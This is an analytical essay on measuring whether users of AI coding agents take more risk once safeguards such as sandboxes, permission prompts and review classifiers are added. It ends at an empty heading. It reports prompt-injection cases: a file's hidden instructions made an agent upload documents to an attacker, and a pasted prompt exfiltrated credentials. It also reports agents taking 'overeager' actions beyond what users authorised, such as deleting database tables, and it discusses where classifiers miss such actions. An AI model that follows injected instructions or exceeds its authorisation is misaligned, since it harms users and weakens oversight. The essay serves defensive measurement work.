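# Detecting risk compensation in AI agent deployment telemetry

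## Risk compensation and the safeguards of AI agents

Risk compensation means taking more risks because one feels better protected. The idea comes from road safety, where researchers have argued since the 1970s about whether drivers with seat belts and better brakes take less care. The same question now arises for AI agents. An agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task over many steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. It acts through tool calls, in which the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as to run a command, send an email or delete a file, and ordinary software executes the request and returns the result. Some of these actions are irreversible, so companies that sell agents add safeguards, which are product features meant to prevent or limit harm from an agent's actions. Users may then give the safer agent work they would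 previously have done themselves. Agent products record events such as tool calls, permission decisions and waiting times, and these records, called telemetry, should contain traces of a change in users' behaviour.

### How the safeguards limit harm

The simplest safeguard is the permission prompt, which requires the user to approve a risky tool call before it runs. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, could at first read files freely but needed approval to write files, run shell commands or use the network. A prompt protects only a user who reads it, and Anthropic found that the more prompts users saw, the less attention they paid to each one.

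A sandbox works without anyone's attention because the operating system confines the agent's process and blocks forbidden actions, whatever the model attempts or the user wants. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a design in which the agent can change files only inside its working directory and can reach the internet only through a proxy that restricts which domains it may contact. The design needs both restrictions because a hijacked agent could send out the user's secret keys over an open network, or use an open filesystem to break out of the sandbox and reach the network. Inside the sandbox the agent mostly works without asking, and Anthropic counted 84% fewer permission prompts as a result. The sandbox still leaves gaps. In one case, hidden instructions in a file led Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account.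 The upload went through Anthropic's own servers, which the product has to allow.

A reviewing classifier is a model that allows or blocks each action an agent proposes. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's version, auto mode, catches roughly 83% of "overeager" actions before they execute. Such classifiers look for actions that depart from what the user wanted, so they have little basis for blocking a harmful action when the user's own instruction is the problem. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. Claude sent out the employee's credentials in 24 of 25 runs of that prompt.

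Rollback tries to undo an agent's actions after they happen. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes a decades-old rollback pattern called the saga, which pairs each step of a workflow with a compensating action that runs automatically if a later step fails. A compensating action can release a held budget or cancel a pending charge, but it cannot recover a forfeited deposit or make someone forget an email they have read. Restoring an earlier state and trying again is also unsafe, because the agent may write a slightly different request the second time.

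### The evidence from the roads

In 1938 the psychologists Gibson and Crooks observed that more efficient brakes would not in themselves make driving safer, because drivers soon learn the new stopping distance and keep the same relative margin. The economist Sam Peltzman built a model of this idea in 1975. In *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, Vrolix (2006) explains that drivers in this model want both safety and "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and the like. A seat belt lowers the chance of death at any given intensity, so a driver gives up less safety by driving more intensely, and a rational driver does so. The model predicts the direction of the response but not its size.

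To measure the size of the effect, Peltzman had to estimate a counterfactual, the road death rate the United States would have had without the federal rules of the 1960s, which required seat belts, padded instrument panels and other devices. Using data from 1947 to 1972, Peltzman related deaths before the rules to alcohol, youth, speed, income and other factors, projected the death rate forward, and compared the projection with the actual rate. In an interview with Chicago Booth Review (2016), Peltzman recalled that the comparison showed no benefit from the rules. Deaths had also shifted from drivers to pedestrians, and accidents with only property damage had increased, as one would expect if protected drivers drove more aggressively.

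This result depends entirely on a projected counterfactual, which nobody can observe. If the model projects too few deaths, a real benefit disappears from the estimate. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, contrasted the result with studies in which belts and federal design standards substantially reduced occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, ran a similar analysis with data up to 1981 and more variables, such as car weight and truck traffic. They found some offsetting behaviour, but the devices' own effect was much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offset. Given these findings, I would not put much weight on the 1975 figure, though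 the mechanism remains plausible.

Random assignment avoids the projection. Researchers let chance decide who gets the safeguard, so apart from chance differences, the two groups differ only in whether they have it. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, did this with taxi drivers in Munich. Some drivers got cabs with anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking under hard braking, and others got cabs without them. The researchers collected accident data for 1981 to 1983 and data on driving and attitudes for 1985 and 1986. There were engineering grounds to hope for a clear gain. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, cites a German prediction that fitting every car with the brakes could cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%.

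The Munich cabs with anti-lock brakes, however, did not have fewer crashes overall, as some types became rarer and others more common. Vrolix adds that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster, turned more sharply and held their lanes less accurately. Evans thinks the brakes still reduced harm, because the crashes they seemed to induce were milder than those they prevented. According to Vrolix, though, a further year of data from the same taxi company showed no difference in severity, which makes this less certain.

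Other studies of the same brakes differ on whether they change how people drive. Vrolix reports that in Oslo, taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the car ahead by 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without them. But the American road-safety agency NHTSA found no significant difference in speed, following distance or lane changes when it lent drivers instrumented cars for two months, one month with anti-lock brakes and one month without.

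A finding of "no significant difference" depends on the precision of the estimate as well as on how people drove. Any estimate from a sample is partly due to chance, and its standard error is roughly how far it would typically move if researchers repeated the study on fresh data. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. If researchers built such intervals in many repeated studies, about 95% of them would contain the true value.

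Vrolix reports, from crash records in five American states, that cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead on wet roads, with a standard error of 8 points and an interval of about 16% to 48%. The same cars were 30% more likely to be hit from behind, with a standard error of 14 points. The net effect was 3%, with a standard error of 8 points, so the interval includes zero and changes of more than 10% in either direction. The rise in hits from behind could be a mechanical change, meaning a change in the numbers caused by how the safeguard works rather than by careless driving. A car that stops in a shorter distance is easier for a following car with ordinary brakes to hit.

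### Seat belts and the case against large offsets

The best-known evidence against a large offset is Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003). They studied all fifty American states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, when nearly all of them passed seat-belt laws at different dates. They separated deaths among car occupants from deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom seat belts don't protect. If belted drivers become careless, deaths in the second group should rise.

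The difficulty is that danger is a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so makes them move together even where neither affects the other. Where driving is more dangerous, more people buckle up and more people die, so a simple comparison makes belts look harmful. Cohen and Einav reproduced some of the earlier findings of risk compensation, but when they used only the differences in belt use caused by the laws, the effect on people outside cars was no longer statistically significant. Belts did save the people wearing them. Cohen and Einav estimated that each additional percentage point of belt use saved 136 lives, and that going from 68% to 90% would save roughly 1,500 to 3,000 a year.

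The federal government had expected 5,536 lives to be saved. Deaths among people outside cars did not rise significantly, so the shortfall may not be due to risk compensation. Cohen and Einav cite research in which more risk-averse people were more likely to comply with belt laws, so the people who started wearing belts first may have been those least likely to crash. A safeguard that falls short of its forecast is therefore not enough evidence of risk compensation, because the forecast may have been wrong about who would use it.

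Their main result has held up. Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, replicated the estimates for car occupants, added 22 years of data and used newer statistical methods. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, gives the updated figure as 5 to 9% fewer occupant deaths under laws that let police stop a car for a belt violation alone.

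Some seat-belt studies do find an offset. In one that Vrolix describes, covering the 50 states from 1975 to 1987, car occupant deaths fell by about 8%, while in states with weaker enforcement pedestrian deaths rose by 8.7% and cyclist deaths by 14.3%. Cohen and Einav count about 35,000 occupant deaths a year and 5,000 among everyone else. An 8% fall in occupant deaths would therefore save about 2,800 lives, and even a 14.3% rise in the other deaths would add only about 700. On this rough calculation, the offset cancels no more than about a quarter of the benefit.

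People may respond to some safeguards much more than to others. Evans notes that most drivers do not know about the protective beams in their car doors, so they can hardly respond to them. In contrast, a five-year count found that 177 pedestrians were hit at 400 painted crossings and 31 at 400 unpainted ones. After allowing for heavier foot traffic at the painted crossings, the risk there was still about double. Evans takes this as clear evidence that paint gave pedestrians a false sense of security. I am a little less sure, because a city may well paint the crossings where traffic is worst.

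The size of the offset has to be measured for each safeguard. The seat-belt evidence rules out the psychologist Gerald Wilde's claim that people always return to the level of risk they are willing to accept, which would make offsets practically complete. But it doesn't show that offsets are absent, and the taxi-driver evidence suggests that they are large for some safeguards.

### What agent users could do differently

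Vrolix collects several conditions that make compensation more likely. People must notice the safeguard, have something to gain by changing their behaviour, and be free to change it. Agent safeguards often meet all three conditions. A user notices when the prompts stop, saves time by delegating more, and in many products can change the settings. Road research also suggests that people compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for measures that reduce the harm from them, partly because drivers get immediate feedback from better brakes and none from an airbag. Rollback is harder to place because it limits the harm from mistakes, as an airbag does, but a user who has pressed undo a few times knows that it works.

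Users of a better-protected agent could respond in four ways:

- They could hand over riskier tasks, such as a change to a live database where they had earlier let the agent touch only a test copy.
- They could hand over more tasks of the same kind, in which case total harm can rise even if no single task becomes more dangerous.
- They could check less, by approving requests without reading them or leaving the agent to run overnight.
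- They could grant wider permissions, such as a standing rule that lets the agent send email without asking again.

Sometimes a product is meant to let users check less. Anthropic writes that a tight perimeter lets users relax their oversight, and it offers one set-up so that the agent can run unattended. Drivers benefit from arriving sooner, and users benefit from getting a day's work done without watching it. Such benefits may justify some added risk, so detecting an offset is not enough by itself to reject a safeguard.

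No published study appears to measure the offset directly in the logs of deployed agents. Bhatia and Neuman discuss a related concern, mainly about developers. They hypothesize that if rollback makes mistakes easy to undo, developers may let an agent act on a less certain guess about what the user wants, because asking for confirmation annoys people. They write that "the effect has not been measured". Anthropic's published figures describe how people behave with its safeguards in place, but not how the same users would have behaved over the same months without them.

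## How much of a safeguard's benefit users give back

Energy economists have long studied a similar problem, the "rebound effect". Someone who buys a more efficient car may drive more, and so save less fuel than engineers expected. Researchers usually report the effect as a percentage of the expected saving, according to CREDS, a British research centre on energy demand. Their estimates vary widely, which *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner) attributes partly to differing definitions. Estimates for AI agents will vary too unless analysts agree on what harm to count and what to compare it with.

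### Harmful actions per user per week

A convenient unit is one user's week with an agent. Let H be the expected number of harmful, irreversible actions that get through in that week:

H = N × q × m × (1 − s) × (1 − u)

- N is the number of actions the user delegates to the agent.
- q is the irreversibility mix, the share of those actions whose effects nobody can undo at reasonable cost.
- m is the chance that an irreversible action will do harm if nothing stops it.
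- s is the chance that the safeguard stops a harmful action.
- u is the chance that the user stops it, for example by refusing a permission request.

Logs record N directly, but analysts have to infer q and u from other signals.

The engineering effect of a safeguard is the fall in H that it would bring if users behaved exactly as before. The offset share is the fraction of that fall that users' changed behaviour cancels:

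offset share = (H after − H with unchanged users) ÷ (H before − H with unchanged users)

An offset share of 0 means users gave back none of the safeguard's benefit, and 1 means they gave back all of it. A value above 1 means the safeguard has left people worse off. A negative value means users became more careful.

Evans uses almost the same quantity for roads. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, the actual change in safety equals (1 + f) times the engineering change, so the offset share is −f. In one experiment Evans describes, drivers at a crossing had to pull out in front of an oncoming car, sometimes with their own car's full acceleration and sometimes with less. Full acceleration gave them an extra safety margin of 0.50 seconds, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which gave back 74% of the extra margin. We can't infer from this how many crashes would follow.

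Evans dislikes names such as "risk compensation" because they assume a cause that the numbers alone cannot establish. The offset share cannot establish a cause either. If a better model comes out in the same month as the safeguard, users may delegate more because of the model. The offset share also depends on an estimate of what would have happened if users had not changed their behavior, and a forecast may estimate this poorly, as it did for the seat-belt laws.

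### An invented example

Suppose that, before any safeguard is added, a user delegates 1,000 actions a week and 0.8% of them are irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. The other numbers here are invented. If 1% of the irreversible actions would do harm without intervention, and the user catches 15% of those, then H = 1,000 × 0.008 × 0.01 × 0.85 = 0.068 harmful actions a week, or about one every 15 weeks.

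The company now adds a safeguard that stops 80% of harmful actions. If the user's behavior doesn't change, H falls to 0.0136, or one harmful action about every 74 weeks. The engineering effect is the size of this drop, 0.0544.

But once the user notices that the agent has become safer, they delegate 1,250 actions a week. The share of irreversible actions doubles to 1.6%, and the user now catches only 5% of harmful ones. H is then 1,250 × 0.016 × 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.038. Harm is still 44% lower than before the safeguard, so the safeguard was worth adding, but the offset share is (0.038 − 0.0136) ÷ 0.0544, or 45%.

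The user took 1.25 times as many actions, and a riskier mix of actions doubled exposure. The share of harmful actions that get past the user rose from 85% to 95%, a factor of 1.12. Together, these changes multiply the user's exposure by 2.79. Separately, they would produce offset shares of 6%, 25% and 3%, which add up to only 34%. The rest of the 45% total comes from their combination, because the additional actions are also riskier and less closely checked. The 45% therefore can't be divided among the three changes in a unique way. The logarithms of the factors do add up, however, and on that scale the riskier mix accounts for about two-thirds of the response.

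A safeguard that stops a share s of harmful actions lets through 1 − s, so exposure would have to grow by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s) to cancel the benefit completely. This break-even factor is 5 when s = 80%, and the user in the example is well short of it. When s = 50%, it is only 2.

Kahn, Marseille and Auvert (2006) calculated this for a medical safeguard in *Cost-Effectiveness of Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in a South African Setting*. A trial had found that circumcision cut men's risk of acquiring HIV by 60%, so risky behaviour would have to rise by 150% to cancel the benefit. The circumcised men in the trial had 18% more sexual contacts than the control group. Kahn and colleagues assumed a 25% rise outside the trial, which would reduce the protection from 60% to 50%, an offset share of one-sixth. If circumcision protected by only 34%, the low end of their range, a 52% rise in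 risky behaviour would cancel the benefit.

The more effective an older protection was, the more harm results from dropping it. A user who catches 15% of harmful actions and then stops checking altogether raises harm by only 18%. A user who had caught 90% would raise it tenfold, which is more than a safeguard with s = 80% can make up for. Grant, Mukandavire and colleagues (2017), in *When are declines in condom use while using PrEP a concern?*, found the same pattern when they modelled the use of PrEP, a drug that prevents HIV infection, among sex workers in Johannesburg. A woman could stop using condoms without raising her HIV risk if the drug protected her at least as well as her previous condom use had. Risk could rise most for women who had used condoms consistently but took the drug irregularly. The corresponding worry for agents is that careful reviewers will come to rely on a mediocre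 safeguard.

### When the safeguard and the user miss the same actions

Multiplying (1 − s) by (1 − u) assumes that s and u are independent, meaning that the user is just as likely to catch an action the safeguard misses as one it stops. This is doubtful, because some dangerous commands are easier than others for both the safeguard and the user to recognize. If s and u are not independent, u has to be the user's catch rate among the actions the safeguard misses.

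Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study with 1,053 hired testers. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it allowed, so both caught 137 and neither caught the remaining 110.

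The testers therefore caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. The simple formula, which assumes independence, predicts that about 100 commands would get past both, so it underestimates harm by roughly a tenth. That error is tolerable, but it is small mainly because the testers caught so few commands. They were also working in a test environment, and people may read prompts more carefully when their own code is at stake.

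The error can be much larger. If the user in the invented example catches only actions that the safeguard would stop anyway, less checking doesn't let any more harmful actions through. If the user instead catches only actions that the safeguard misses, the two together stop 95% of harmful actions, and a fall in u from 15% to 5% triples the number that get through.

### Allowing for severity

H counts the loss of an afternoon's work and the loss of a customer database as one harmful action each. Multiplying H by w, the average severity of the harms, corrects for this. In a separate analysis of real sessions, Anthropic graded harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scores 10. This scale ranks harms, but a 7 isn't seven times as bad as a 1, so analysts need to measure w in a unit they can average,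 such as the cost of repair.

The severity of harmful actions can change the conclusion. In the invented example, a 79% rise in their average severity would cancel the remaining benefit. A rise that large is plausible if users move from test copies to live systems.

### Choosing the denominator

Analysts can divide the same count of harmful actions by the number of all actions, sessions, users or completed tasks, and the resulting rates can move in opposite directions. The table extends the invented example with more invented numbers, in which the user runs fewer but longer sessions and completes more tasks.

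| Harm per | Units per user-week before | Units per user-week after | Change in harm per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-week | 1 | 1 | −44% |
| Action | 1,000 | 1,250 | −55% |
| Irreversible action | 8 | 20 | −78% |
| Session | 50 | 25 | +12% |
| Completed task | 40 | 60 | −63% |

Harm per action looks better than harm per user because the additional actions increase the denominator. Harm per irreversible action looks better still because it ignores the change in the share of actions that are irreversible, which is the largest part of users' response to the safeguard. The rise in harm per session comes only from longer sessions. If the safer product also attracted twice as many users, total harm would rise by 12%, even though each user would face less harm.

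The same divergence appeared at a real company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers as their firm adopted AI coding tools. With heavy AI use, reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) rose by a factor of 1.4 per developer, and all pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) rose by a factor of 1.8, so reverts per pull request fell by about 22%. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Someone who looked only at reverts per pull request would have missed the rise in reverts per developer, though this rise is not an offset because the tools are not a safeguard.

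In Anthropic's analysis of real sessions, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But the sample contained only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, so these are not rates for all sessions. The rates are also per session, and sessions in the two modes may differ in length. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode. The comparison leaves out harm that users explicitly asked for, even though asking for riskier work is one of the main ways to compensate.

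Harm per user-week is the best default for measuring risk compensation, because users can respond to the safeguard by changing their number of actions, sessions and tasks. Analysts should keep the group of users fixed so that newcomers don't change the average. They can use harm per completed task instead to judge whether the work is worth the risk.

### Measuring how much the safeguard stops

To estimate s, a company tests the safeguard on actions it knows to be harmful and counts how many it blocks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports such a test from March 2026. It used 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

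The classifier starts with a fast yes-or-no filter. If the filter flags an action, a slower check reasons about it before deciding whether to block it. The filter alone missed 6.6% of overeager actions and flagged 8.5% of benign ones in a sample of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. With the slower check, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of benign actions but missed 17% of overeager ones, so it caught roughly 83%, as mentioned earlier.

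The sample has only 52 actions. If 17% means nine misses, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 9% to 30%, so the break-even factor could be anywhere from about 3 to 11. The sample also leaves out any actions that nobody noticed. If the classifier tends to miss what people miss, as it did in the study with paid testers, its real s is lower than 83%.

When harm is rare, even a 0.4% rate of false blocks produces far more false blocks than correct ones. The user in the invented example would see about four false blocks a week at the original 1,000 actions, or around 60 for every irreversible harm the classifier stopped. The number of blocks in the logs is therefore a poor measure of the harm prevented.

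### Why s can fall when users bring harder cases

The value of s depends on both the safeguard and the tasks. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent denied 90.3% of artificially generated overeager actions. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested Claude Code's auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not, and found that it missed 81% of the dangerous actions. With s at 19%, a 23% rise in exposure would cancel the safeguard's benefit.

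Some of these misses occurred because auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without the classifier checking the edits. Such edits made up 36.8% of the actions that changed anything. Even among the actions the classifier checked, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the workload was so different.

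*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with a different model as its classifier. On one set of tasks, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7% when the agent ran without approval. On another set, where the harm was hidden inside a tool that the user asked the agent to run, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%. The runs without approval also used different agent software, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests reductions of only about 25% and 12%. In one case, the user asked for a database migration, and the command that ran it also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command because the deletion did not appear in the request or the command itself.

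Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's history. Riskier delegation could well produce more of these misses, because someone who hands over a live database will probably give more instructions that seem to permit a dangerous step without naming it.

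The engineering effect uses the value of s for the old tasks, so any fall in s caused by users' new choices counts as part of the offset. In the invented example, the remaining benefit disappears if s falls from 80% to about 64%. Analysts can look for such a fall by running the same version of the classifier on recorded actions from before and after the launch, without letting it block anything. They would need people to label the harmful actions in both sets, including those no user or safeguard had caught.

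## The signals in agent logs: task risk, approvals, review time and permissions

Analysts have to infer two parts of the harm formula, the irreversibility mix and the user's catch rate, from raw events. The irreversibility mix indicates how risky the work is. The auto-approve rate and review time indicate how closely people check it, and permission grants show how much the agent may do without asking. All of these measures can be wrong, and a new safeguard can change them even if users behave as before.

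### What the logs record

Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes the events that Claude Code can export to a customer's systems. Each permission decision produces a `tool_decision` event containing the tool's name, the decision (accept or reject) and its source. Four of the six possible sources are responses from a person: "yes", "yes and don't ask again", "no", and closing the prompt without answering. The fifth, "hook", means a script the customer installed made the decision. The sixth, "config", means Claude Code decided without asking anyone.

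Claude Code logs "config" when a saved rule, a company policy, the permission mode or an earlier grant for the session allows the action, and also when the tool is harmless. The event doesn't show which of these applied, so an auto-approve rate computed as the share of accepted actions that no person approved mixes routine file reads with actions that a broad new rule allowed.

Another event, `permission_mode_changed`, helps to separate these cases. It records each switch, for example from manual approval to auto mode, and usually what triggered it. But if a session starts in bypass mode, which skips permission prompts, and stays there, it produces no such event. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

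Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has similar records, described in OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. The main differences are these:

| What the analyst needs | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Settings, a hook or one of four user responses | Settings, the user or an automatic reviewer |
| Approval for the rest of the session | Same value as a one-time approval | Its own value |
| Time spent waiting for a person | A timed record for each request, in beta | No direct measure |
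| Permission mode | An event at each change | Recorded when a conversation starts |

A change in logging can look like a change in behaviour. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code recorded some failed permission requests as refusals by the user, but it now records them as "config". Recorded user refusals would therefore fall after the update even if users were just as careful as before. In March 2026, Codex began logging approvals by its automatic reviewer under a separate source, according to OpenAI's *codex-otel*. Companies often ship safeguards and logging changes in the same update, so analysts should record the software version with every event. Claude Code leaves the version out of its exported metrics unless the customer chooses to include it.

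### Grading actions for irreversibility

No event has a field that records whether an action is irreversible. By default, Claude Code's log shows that the agent used the shell but not which command it ran. Even the full command may not be enough to judge the risk. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, gives the example of `python script.py`, which can be safe or unsafe depending on what the file contains. Analysts therefore ask a language model to read each action in context and grade its risk.

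Anthropic did this in February 2026 for 998,481 tool calls, sampled at random from the API that other companies use to run agents on its models. Using each call and the conversation that led to it, Claude classified 0.8% of the calls as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic could not distinguish real actions from tests, so some of these emails may have reached nobody. Sampling by call also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, such as coding agents that repeatedly edit files.

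The share is much higher when measured by task instead of by call. If irreversible calls were spread at random, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. In practice they probably cluster in certain tasks, so the real figure would be lower, but still far above 0.8%. An analyst should choose one unit and use it throughout.

The more serious problem is the grader's mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of irreversible calls that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of reversible calls that it flags. Suppose, for illustration, that the sensitivity is 90%, the false-positive rate is 1%, and 800 of 100,000 calls are irreversible. The grader then flags 720 of the irreversible calls and 992 of the 99,200 reversible ones. The measured share of irreversible calls is 1.7%, about twice the true share of 0.8%, and 58% of the flags are wrong. A 1% false-positive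 rate produces this many wrong flags because there are 124 reversible calls for every irreversible one.

A larger sample doesn't help with this. With nearly a million calls, chance alone would move Anthropic's 0.8% by only about 0.02 percentage points either way, treating the calls as independent. Errors in grading could move it much further. If q is the true irreversible share, then

measured share = sensitivity × q + false-positive rate × (1 − q)

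and solving for q gives

q = (measured share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With 90% sensitivity and no false positives, a measured share of 0.8% would mean a true share of 0.89%. With the same sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the true share would be 0.45%.

False positives also make increases look smaller than they are. Suppose users respond to a safeguard by doubling the irreversible share from 0.8% to 1.6%, as in the earlier invented example. The grader with 90% sensitivity and 1% false positives would measure a rise from 1.7% to 2.4%, which is an increase of 42% instead of 100%. An analyst who used the uncorrected figures would badly underestimate the offset.

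The error can also be in the opposite direction if the safeguard changes how the grader rates a transcript. A message that a classifier has blocked something might make the surrounding actions look more dangerous. If that raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.5%, the measured share would rise by 29% with no change in what users did. Analysts can reduce this risk by removing traces of the safeguard from transcripts before grading and using the same grader and instructions throughout.

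### Correcting the grader with labels from people

Analysts can estimate the grader's errors by having people label a sample of actions. They should sample flagged and unflagged actions separately, then weight each group by its share of all actions. A simple random sample would waste labelling effort, because more than 99% of the actions in it will be reversible.

In the invented example, people might label 500 flagged calls and find that 42% are irreversible. They might also label 5,000 unflagged calls and find four irreversible ones, or 0.08%. The estimate is then

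q = 0.0171 × 0.42 + 0.9829 × 0.0008 = 0.8%

with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 0.95%. Labelling 5,500 calls at random would give an interval of about 0.6% to 1.0%, nearly twice as wide. The four misses contribute a lot of the remaining uncertainty, because each stands for a large number of unlabelled calls. It would help to sample more heavily from unflagged calls to tools that send, delete or publish things, again with weights.

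The sample should include enough actions from users with and without the safeguard to estimate the grading errors for each group. A correction based only on the old tasks could fail on the new ones, since riskier work may be harder to grade. Labelling also requires permission to read the data. Anthropic could not inspect the underlying calls by hand under its privacy rules, and it validated the grades against internal data where possible.

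That validation also found that when Claude labeled a tool call as having no human involvement, the label was nearly always right, but it sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimate that 73% of calls had a human in the loop as an upper bound. An analyst who used this method could miss a real decline in supervision.

People who label agent actions need a fixed definition of "irreversible", especially when the new safeguard is rollback. Once a product can restore deleted files, deletions become reversible, and the share of actions labeled irreversible falls even if users delegate the same tasks. To detect risk compensation, labelers should judge every action as though the new safeguard did not exist.

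### What approval rates reveal about supervision

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before starting work. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex.

That is plausible, but these two numbers don't establish it. Most prompts are probably for safe commands, which a careful user would also approve. People may also reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. The study with hired testers is stronger evidence, because few of them refused a clearly dangerous command.

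Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about these decisions. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a preference. They also describe an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of those in which the agent overstepped.

The approval rate also would barely change if a user stopped looking for danger. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and the user refuses 15% of those. If the user stopped looking altogether, their chance of catching a harmful action would fall from 15% to zero, but an approval rate of 97% would rise only to 97.015%. That change would be too small to notice among the refusals of commands that were merely unhelpful.

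### Why review time is hard to read

Review time is how long a person takes to decide on a permission request after it appears. Anthropic's Claude Code records this in a span (a log record with a duration) named `tool.blocked_on_user`, which gives the wait in milliseconds, the decision and its source. An analyst should keep only the spans where the source is a person. Claude Code turns this kind of tracing off by default.

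For Codex, analysts have only a rougher measure of the approval wait. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project that analyses recorded agent runs, subtracts the time a command took to run from the time between the request and the recorded result. The remainder includes time spent starting the shell and scheduling the command as well as waiting for approval, so TraceLab treats it as an upper bound on the wait.

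Even an exact wait time is a poor measure of reading, because the user may be away from the screen. If someone answers 95 prompts in two seconds each and leaves five waiting for an hour each, the mean wait is about three minutes, although the median is two seconds. Claude Code also records active time, which excludes idle periods, but only for the whole session, not for each prompt.

People who run several agents may let requests pile up and answer them together. Ten requests could each wait ten minutes and then receive one second of attention. To allow for this, an analyst can measure review time from the user's previous decision if that came after the request appeared. The first request would still show a ten-minute review, but each of the others would show one second.

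Some users may review the work outside the approval prompt, by opening the file in an editor before they answer, or by following the agent's work as it happens, so that they already know what they will be asked to approve. Longer viewing time also does not necessarily mean more careful review. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as a language model's work but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

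Very short review times are more informative than long ones. Someone who approves a 60-word command in half a second has almost certainly not read it in the approval prompt, but a five-minute review time may include idle time and doesn't show whether the person read the command. A good summary is therefore the share of approvals made too quickly for the person to have read a request of that length. Idle time cannot inflate this share, so analysts can compare it across users who take breaks of different lengths.

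### Counting standing permissions

A permission grant lets the agent act later without asking. In Claude Code, the clearest sign of a grant is the event logged when the user chooses "yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule. If the user instead types a rule into a settings file, the log shows only the "config" decisions that follow, so analysts also need regular copies of the settings.

Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created a rule that allows some shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so a rule allowing every command that starts with `python` allows almost anything. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who had written a rule had written one with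 hardly any limits.

OpenAI has seen the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. They also found a settings file that always allowed a command for starting Codex with its protections off. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends narrower rules, such as one that allows only a project's tests to run.

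Analysts should weight permission grants by what they allow, because a simple count treats a rule for running tests the same as a rule for running Python. One way is to take the commands that prompted for approval last month and count how many each new rule would have let through. This works less well for interpreters such as Python, because last month's commands may all have been harmless even though the rule allows any code.

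The timing of a grant also matters. The share of users with a shell rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, so a before-and-after comparison over five weeks would show that rise even if the safeguard had no effect. In another 2026 figure from Anthropic, 62% of users had at some time used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. For a fixed group of users, this cumulative count can only rise, so analysts should count new grants in each week instead.

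### How the numbers move when users do not

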